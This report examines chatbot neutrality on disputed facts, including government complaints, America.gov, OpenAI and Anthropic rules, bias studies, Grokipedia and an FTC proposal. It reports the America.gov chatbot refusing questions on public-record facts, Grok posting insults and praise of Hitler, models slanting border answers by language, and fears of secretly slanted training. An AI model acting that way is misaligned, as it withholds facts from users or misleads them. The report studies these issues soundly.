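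In *Chilling Political Dissent*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Calvert (2026) compared the study with a policy statement that the US Federal Trade Commission had proposed the same month. The commission worries that AI companies secretly train models to distort facts for ideological reasons. Calvert objected that all but one of the statement's examples were hypothetical, while the Board had data. That is fair, but the Board's data show a pattern of refusals and not a secret motive, so they can't settle whether the commission's fear is justified.

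### Complaints from India and Turkey

Some governments have complained about particular answers. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini's answer was that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister for information technology, said the answer broke India's internet rules and criminal law. Google responded that it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics.

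On March 1 the ministry advised companies to get the government's permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models in India. It dropped that demand two weeks later after criticism from the industry. In the meantime Google announced that Gemini would restrict answers about elections in India before the country's upcoming vote. Google had announced similar limits for the American election in December 2023, before the minister's complaint, so the minister may not have forced the change.

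More recent Indian advice has addressed media companies. On October 21, 2026, the broadcasting ministry told private television channels to use AI only as an aid (Sultan, *MIB cautions TV channels on AI use*, 2026). It also told them to use approved maps (Hindustan Times, *Centre tells TV channels to pick panellists carefully, mute or cut feed*, 2026). These seem to have been separate instructions, but a channel that used AI to draw a map of Kashmir would presumably have to follow both. About two weeks later, similar advice to streaming services and news sites listed AI-generated content among nine areas that needed more care (Hindustan Times, *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals*, 2026).

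In July 2025, Grok answered users on X with vulgar insults about President Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. An Ankara court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts, and prosecutors opened an investigation. The court could block them because Grok's replies on X are public posts with their own addresses. The same method would not work on a private conversation, or stop Grok from generating similar insults later.

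xAI did change Grok's instructions that week, but Grok had also been posting praise of Hitler, which caused an uproar in many countries. Turkey's influence on the change is therefore impossible to isolate. If the company did adjust its models to suit Turkey, the Oversight Board's test found no sign of it. The following March, Grok 4 Fast wrote every critical flyer and limerick about Turkey's authorities and took the unfavorable side in all 60 of its opinions on them.

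### America.gov

On September 29, 2026, President Trump launched a chatbot on America.gov, a site meant to help people find federal services and information. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Reporters soon found that it contradicted him. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, quoted its answer that official sources did not show widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election. The chatbot also answered that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice.

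The chatbot began declining to answer "political questions" while Trump was speaking at the launch. These included whether Congress had impeached him and whether a court had convicted him of felonies, both of which are matters of public record.

The next morning the answers varied between users. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports asking at about 9:15 and being told that the chatbot did not provide "political commentary, including election results." An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but a colleague in Arkansas got the electoral vote count, 306 for Joe Biden and 232 for Trump. By the time the article appeared that day, Lotz was getting answers again.

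The refusals are well documented, but their cause is not. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published in The Straits Times, said it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The chatbot was still rejecting Trump's claim that inflation under Biden had been the worst ever, so even if someone did intervene, it could still contradict Trump.

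David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. A factual question may be close to a model's threshold for what is too political, so that chance decides whether the model answers. Gemini and Grok may have different thresholds, and the site sometimes reuses stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs a foundation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible but thought the restrictions might also serve the president's politics.

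The refusals began suddenly and covered several embarrassing subjects, so it is quite likely that someone made a deliberate change on the first day. That change alone does not explain the answer in Arkansas the next morning, because any answer stored before the change should have expired by then. Either chance and the two models also played a part, or someone changed the settings more than once.

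A government can reasonably limit a website to passports and benefits, but America.gov promised answers from official sources, and one such source, the National Archives, publishes the electoral vote count. The General Services Administration, a federal agency, did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the restrictions, and the chatbot replied that it could not share its instructions.

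## Attempts to apply the older methods to chatbots, 2024 to 2026

When America.gov's chatbot began refusing questions about Trump's impeachments, outsiders could only guess whether someone had changed its settings. A similar change to a Wikipedia article would have left a dated entry in its history. This is one of several differences that affect how well the older methods work for chatbots.

| | Search engine | Wikipedia | Online map | Chatbot |
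|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the statement? | Mostly the owners of the listed pages | Volunteers | The map company, often from official data | A model, anew for each question |
| Do two users see the same thing? | Not if their countries' rules differ | Yes, within one language edition | Not for some disputed borders | Not reliably, even if they ask in the same words |
| Can outsiders inspect its history? | Only some removal demands | Yes, almost every edit | No | No |
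| Who can correct it? | The page's owner, while the search company can only hide or reorder pages | Almost any reader | The company | The developer, with no guarantee that the error will stay away |

Chatbot answers are harder to check and correct than search results, encyclopedia articles or maps. A model's wording is partly random and may also depend on a user's earlier conversations, so there is no fixed text for a critic to quote or an editor to correct. Companies and researchers have still tried to adapt the older methods.

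### Localized versions of ChatGPT

OpenAI is developing national versions of its chatbot through a program called OpenAI for Countries. In early 2026 it was testing one for students in Estonia, built around the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published on February 6, allows changes to how ChatGPT sounds in a given country, but not to the "substance or balance of facts" in its answers. That rule would forbid what Microsoft did in Encarta, whose American edition credited Bell with inventing the telephone and whose Italian edition credited Meucci.

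OpenAI also promised that whenever the law makes it leave something out, the reply will include a notice giving the type of information removed and the reason, without revealing the information itself. It promised to mark anything it adds as well. Users would learn much more from this than from Google's European search notice, which appears for most names whether or not Google has removed a link.

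The rule has a large exception. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, barred localization from overriding the Spec's stronger rules "except as it relates to legal compliance" (OpenAI, 2025). Google also cited local law when it drew different borders for different countries, so the exception covers many of the cases in which users most need the rule. If India extended its map rules to chatbots, for example, OpenAI could give Indian users the official account of Kashmir, though ChatGPT would improve on Google Maps by telling them it was doing so.

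The promise is also strongest for products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. The Spec only encourages outside developers, and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the same principles. The Estonian pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which schools and universities administer, so OpenAI's best-known example may not be covered by the strictest form of its rule. That probably matters little in Estonia, but it would matter more if an education ministry with strong views on national history ordered a version for its schools.

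A ban on deliberate changes does not prevent accidental ones. Waight and colleagues reported on their companion site that GPT-5.5 was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The balance of an answer could therefore change with the language even if no one had localized the product.

OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and seems to have kept the localization rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found that "the red line principles are unchanged." Those principles include the sentence on localization. Objectivity also remains one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

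OpenAI's promise to mark omissions in every reply appeared in the February announcement, but the 2025 Spec promised only "further transparency" when the company significantly changed a model's behavior because of local law. OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn the more specific promise. But an announcement has less standing than a rule the company uses to train its models, and OpenAI could keep to the general wording in a later version of the Spec without ever adding the notices to replies.

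No outsider seems to have published a test of either commitment by December 2026. Someone with an Estonian student account could test the first fairly easily. They could ask the local and ordinary versions the same questions in Estonian, repeating each one many times because the answers vary, and compare the facts in the replies. Using the same language for both would separate the effect of localization from existing differences between languages. The notices are harder to test because a researcher would first need to know of an omission required by law.

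### Neutrality rules for a model

OpenAI's general rule on disputed questions is close to Wikipedia's. Earlier versions of the Model Spec asked the model to describe significant views fairly, particularly those with support in reliable sources. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the October 2026 version, ChatGPT may take a side when asked but should otherwise be objective. ChatGPT also should not assume that someone wants a particular perspective just because it expects them to like the answer. Asking about Crimea in Russian is surely not a request for the Russian government's view, so changing the answer with the language, as GPT-4 used to do, would break this rule.

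Wikipedia's editors cannot waive their neutrality rule, but OpenAI lets a single user or developer waive its own neutrality rule with an explicit instruction. This is harmless when a student preparing for a debate asks for the best case for one side, because the student knows the answer will be one-sided. But people using a developer's product usually cannot see the developer's instructions. A campaign group could build a chatbot that always argued for one country's claim to a territory, and users might mistake its arguments for the model's ordinary answers. OpenAI's usage policies set some limits on this, but they don't require developers to publish their instructions.

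Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested subjects, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. To avoid false balance, it should also say plainly when the evidence is clear, even if some people won't like it. The same distinction separates the question of who invented the telephone, which is contested, from the Armenian genocide, for which the evidence is clear.

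Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a procedure for deciding which kind of dispute a question involves. Wikipedia's policy has no precise threshold either, as the argument over the first sentence of its article "Gaza genocide" showed. But its editors argued in public, and anyone can read why the proposal to change the sentence failed. If either company trains a model to treat the same claim as contested, users see only the model's answers, not the reasons for that decision.

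More worked examples could help. Wikipedia's talk pages record many difficult cases that editors have had to settle, along with their reasons. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a reader or a model what to do in a hard case. That criticism was about the Spec as a whole, but it applies here too, since few people need an example to work out how a chatbot should describe the shape of the Earth.

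AI companies have tested their own chatbots for neutrality, mostly on American politics. In November 2025 Anthropic published results from a test that used pairs of requests on the same subject from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a Democratic policy and one for a Republican policy. A model scored well if it gave both requests the same quality of help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 percent of the pairs. Yet in the Oversight Board's test a few months later, the same model wrote every protest flyer requested against Trump and refused every one against Xi Jinping.

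These results don't contradict each other, because Anthropic compared political sides within one country and the Board compared countries. Neither tested accuracy. A model could write equally good essays for two parties and still give both sets of readers the same false information about a border.

### Giving a model Wikipedia's rule

Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested whether models could apply Wikipedia's neutrality rule after reading it. They used pairs of sentences from English Wikipedia edits, made between 2004 and 2019, that editors had explained as neutrality fixes. Each pair had the wording an editor objected to and the wording that replaced it. A model saw one sentence and had to label it biased or neutral. Half the sentences were of each kind, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

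The researchers varied how much help the model got. Some prompts only asked for a judgment, some included Wikipedia's policy, and some added a description of the types of biased wording in the data. Each of these came with or without ten labeled examples on the same subject. The total was

3 models × 3 definitions × 2 example conditions × 300 edits = 5,400 judgments,

of which 5,358 were usable. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium.

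On average the models were right 58 percent of the time, and the best prompt reached 64 percent. Adding Wikipedia's policy made no statistically significant difference for any of the three models. This casts doubt on the idea that putting a good rule in a chatbot's instructions will make it neutral.

The models also made different kinds of errors. Without examples, GPT-3.5 labeled 83 percent of the sentences biased, although only half were. With the ten examples, it labeled 59 percent biased. Mistral-Medium labeled too many biased sentences neutral, while GPT-4's errors were roughly balanced between the two kinds. Since all three were given the same sentences and the same policy, each had evidently learned a different standard of neutrality in training. Their explanations suggest that they often relied only on strongly subjective adjectives.

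A score of 64 percent is poor, but the task was harder than it sounds. The correct answer was whatever one Wikipedia editor had decided, and another editor might have left the sentence alone. The models also lacked the surrounding article and sources, which an editor would normally check. In an earlier study that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, people asked to pick out the biased word in a sentence succeeded only 37 percent of the time. The tasks are too different to compare the percentages directly, but the earlier result shows that ordinary readers also struggle to spot bias.

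The age of the models is a bigger problem. The paper first appeared in July 2024, and its models were well out of date by the time it reached a conference in May 2026, as Bayer and Bri point out in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*. Current models may do much better. Companies now also train models on their rules, which may work better than adding a policy to the prompt. But OpenAI still concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

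GPT-4 was better at rewriting biased sentences than the models were at spotting them. It removed 79 percent of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed. But it also made many changes that the editors had not, including to grammar and style, even though it was told to make minimal edits. It added more words than it removed, while the human editors mostly cut.

Some of GPT-4's rewrites were better than the human editor's and some were worse. One sentence said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats," which sounds even more certain, while one of GPT-4's versions was "claims to treat." Another editor objected to calling a photographer "noted," and one GPT-4 version replaced the word with a longer phrase that was just as flattering.

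The researchers then showed paid online workers both versions without saying who wrote which. The workers judged the AI's version more neutral 70 percent of the time and more fluent 61 percent of the time. Its fluency may explain part of the preference for its neutrality, since a smoothly written sentence can seem fairer than a clumsy one.

A chatbot's user is in much the same position as those workers, with a finished paragraph, usually no time to check it, and a general impression of whether it sounds balanced. The study covered only biased wording, which is the easier part of neutrality, and not due weight. An answer could avoid every loaded adjective and still leave out the UN vote on Crimea. The editors of "Gaza genocide" disagreed about due weight, and the user would most need help with it.

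Wikipedia's editors worried about the work the additions would create, because someone has to check each new phrase for invented facts. The English edition has since banned editors from adding LLM output that no human has reviewed, according to Bayer and Bri.

### Retrieval from several language editions

A chatbot can in principle compare Wikipedia's language editions for any user by fetching passages from several of them before it answers. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*. Their dataset, BordIRLines, adds Wikipedia passages to 720 questions from the earlier BorderLines dataset.

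The researchers split Wikipedia articles about each territory and its claimants into paragraphs. For every question, a search program picked the ten paragraphs closest to it in meaning, and the model answered with those in front of it. In all, the program drew on 7,436 paragraphs from 905 articles. The researchers mainly compared three arrangements:

- no documents, so that the model relied on what it had learned in training
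- paragraphs only in the language of the question
- paragraphs in the language of the question, in English and in the languages of the other claimants

For Ceuta, the last of these meant searching Spanish, Arabic and English articles together. The researchers ran each combination ten times and averaged the results.

Searching only in the user's own language made two models less consistent and a third more consistent. On BorderLines' 100-point consistency scale, GPT-4o fell from 79.9 without documents to 77.2, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini fell from 78.6 to 71.7. Command-R, which the company Cohere trained specifically to work with retrieved documents, rose from 64.2 to 74.3. The drop for the two OpenAI models makes sense if each Wikipedia edition leans toward the claims common in its own language. A chatbot that searches only Spanish pages for Spanish-speaking users would then pass on the differences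 between editions.

Searching in several languages worked better, and Command-R's consistency rose further, to 78.7. It also reduced the models' tendency to name the country whose language the user was writing in. Command-R's bias score fell from 28.7 without documents to 12.2 with documents in the user's language and 5.9 with documents in several languages. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 23.6 without documents to 0.9 with documents in several languages.

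In another experiment, the researchers gave models paragraphs only in a language other than the question's, and the answers tended to favor the other side instead. A company that controls which documents a chatbot retrieves can therefore change what it tells people about a border without retraining the model.

These are large improvements for a method that needs no retraining, but Li and colleagues also report results that make it less clear why it worked. Overall consistency was highest when every user's question retrieved only English documents, as expected when all the answers come from the same set of articles. A high consistency score therefore doesn't prove that a model has weighed several perspectives, since a model that gave everyone the same single perspective would score even higher.

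An LLM classified only 21.5 percent of the retrieved paragraphs as directly about who owned the territory. GPT-4o was about as consistent with only the irrelevant paragraphs as with only the relevant ones, so something other than the competing claims may account for some of the improvement.

English speakers benefited least from the extra languages. When someone asked in English, about 94 percent of the paragraphs the program retrieved were in English, even though paragraphs in the claimants' languages were also available. The program was supposed to match by meaning, but it tended to favor text in the language of the question. A developer could correct this by reserving some of the ten places for each claimant's language.

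Giving models the same document did not always produce the same answer either. The Spratly Islands in the South China Sea have six claimants. In one test, GPT-4o received the same neutral English paragraph about them with questions in Vietnamese and in Chinese. Asked in Vietnamese, it chose Vietnam and called that country's claims "well-established." Asked in Chinese, it chose China and mentioned that the Chinese province of Hainan administered the islands. Each time, the model used the part of the paragraph that supported the answer it already tended to give.

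Like BorderLines, the test required models to choose one country, so the scores can't show whether retrieval helps a chatbot explain who claims what.

The results for Crimea were better. GPT-4o-mini favored Russia without documents but consistently answered "Ukraine" with them, because most of the retrieved paragraphs supported Ukraine's claim. But this also means the answers depend on what the editions contain. A program that searched Croatian Wikipedia in 2015 would have retrieved the far right's account of Jasenovac, and one that used Ruwiki would retrieve the Russian government's account of Donetsk. The researchers also made the search easier than in real life by including only articles about the territory and the countries involved. A commercial chatbot searches the open web, which includes copied state media and campaign sites.

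### Grokipedia

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its chatbot, Grok. It opened with almost 900,000 English articles, and Musk presented it as a cure for what he considered Wikipedia's left-wing bias. Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to make them.

The Cornell researchers Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis collected nearly all of Grokipedia within weeks of its launch and compared it with Wikipedia in *What Did Elon Change?* (2025). Much of the text closely followed Wikipedia's, and over half the articles carried a notice that they were adapted from it. Others had no notice but were still very similar. Grokipedia's articles were much longer on average, and the two encyclopedias differed most on elected officials and controversial subjects.

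This is close to the pattern in Ruwiki. A reader who checks Grokipedia on an uncontroversial subject may well be checking Wikipedia's work.

Grokipedia's sources differed from Wikipedia's more than its text did. It was much more likely to cite websites that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have banned, and it had dozens of citations to sites such as Infowars, which publishes conspiracy theories, and the neo-Nazi site Stormfront. Using Wikipedia's own ratings of sources favors Wikipedia, but Triedman and Mantzarlis found a similar gap with ratings by outside scholars, and Stormfront is a poor source on history by almost any standard. They did not check whether the articles were accurate, so their comparison doesn't show how often either encyclopedia is wrong.

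Grokipedia gives every reader the same text, which is an advantage over asking Grok directly because a critic can quote an article and two people can discuss the same sentence. But it lacks a community that can overrule the publisher. Wales failed to change the opening of Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article, whereas xAI controls the model that writes Grokipedia and evaluates complaints about it.

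Grokipedia may also influence people who never visit the site. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that ChatGPT was citing it in some answers. In those answers, one company's model relied on text that another company's model had written, much as Google's panel once relied on an old copy of a Wikipedia article about Oxford.

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

In the United States, a consumer protection agency has proposed to treat some slanted answers as a form of fraud. The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, asked for public comments until July 31, 2026, on a policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' answers for ideological reasons. A federal law bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The proposed argument runs as follows:

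1. Companies lead customers to expect accurate and objective answers, either by saying so or by implication.
2. A company secretly trains its model to serve an ideological aim instead.
3. Customers therefore get something other than what they reasonably expected, which may be illegal deception.

Under this theory, a company commits the offense by hiding its chatbot's slant, so one that openly sold a conservative or socialist chatbot would mislead nobody. The approach could encourage disclosure, which most of the older services were bad at. It also makes promises such as OpenAI's rule on localization somewhat enforceable, because a company that publishes a commitment to objectivity and secretly breaks it has made a fairly clear false statement to its customers. However, companies may respond by promising less.

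The obvious objection is that the government would be policing speech. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, so the FTC would have a strong case against a company that advertised neutrality while its internal documents described a plan to favor one party. The phrase about implied promises is more troubling. If merely offering a chatbot implies that it is objective, officials could investigate any answer they considered slanted, and they would have to decide what the objective answer was. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. That case concerned social media, not chatbots, but the FTC would find its reasoning difficult to avoid.

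Such a standard would be easiest to apply to facts that the evidence settles, such as who won the 2020 election. But governments are often parties to disputes over facts. The administration, which worries about ideological distortion, has itself renamed the Gulf of Mexico by order and asked which private maps had followed. When the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced the proposal, he said that the final policy would advance "President Donald Trump's goal of expanding America's global dominance in artificial intelligence." An agency that describes its work this way is poorly placed to judge whether a chatbot is being fair to the president.

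The proposal also aims at state governments. In December 2025 Trump ordered the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models." The commission's example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, a law against discrimination by automated systems, which it says appears to make companies change their models' output to serve the state's ideology. The commission argues that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict. That would stop states from creating their own versions of a chatbot's answers, like the country versions of Google Maps. But the proposal treats a model's answer before any such adjustment as the truthful one, although the training text behind it may already contain copied propaganda.

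Both sitting commissioners voted to publish the proposal. As Calvert objected, nearly all the statement's examples are hypothetical, so the FTC has yet to show publicly that companies are doing what it fears. It does not appear to have adopted a final version by December 2026. Even a final statement would only explain how the agency interprets existing law, and the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case it brought.
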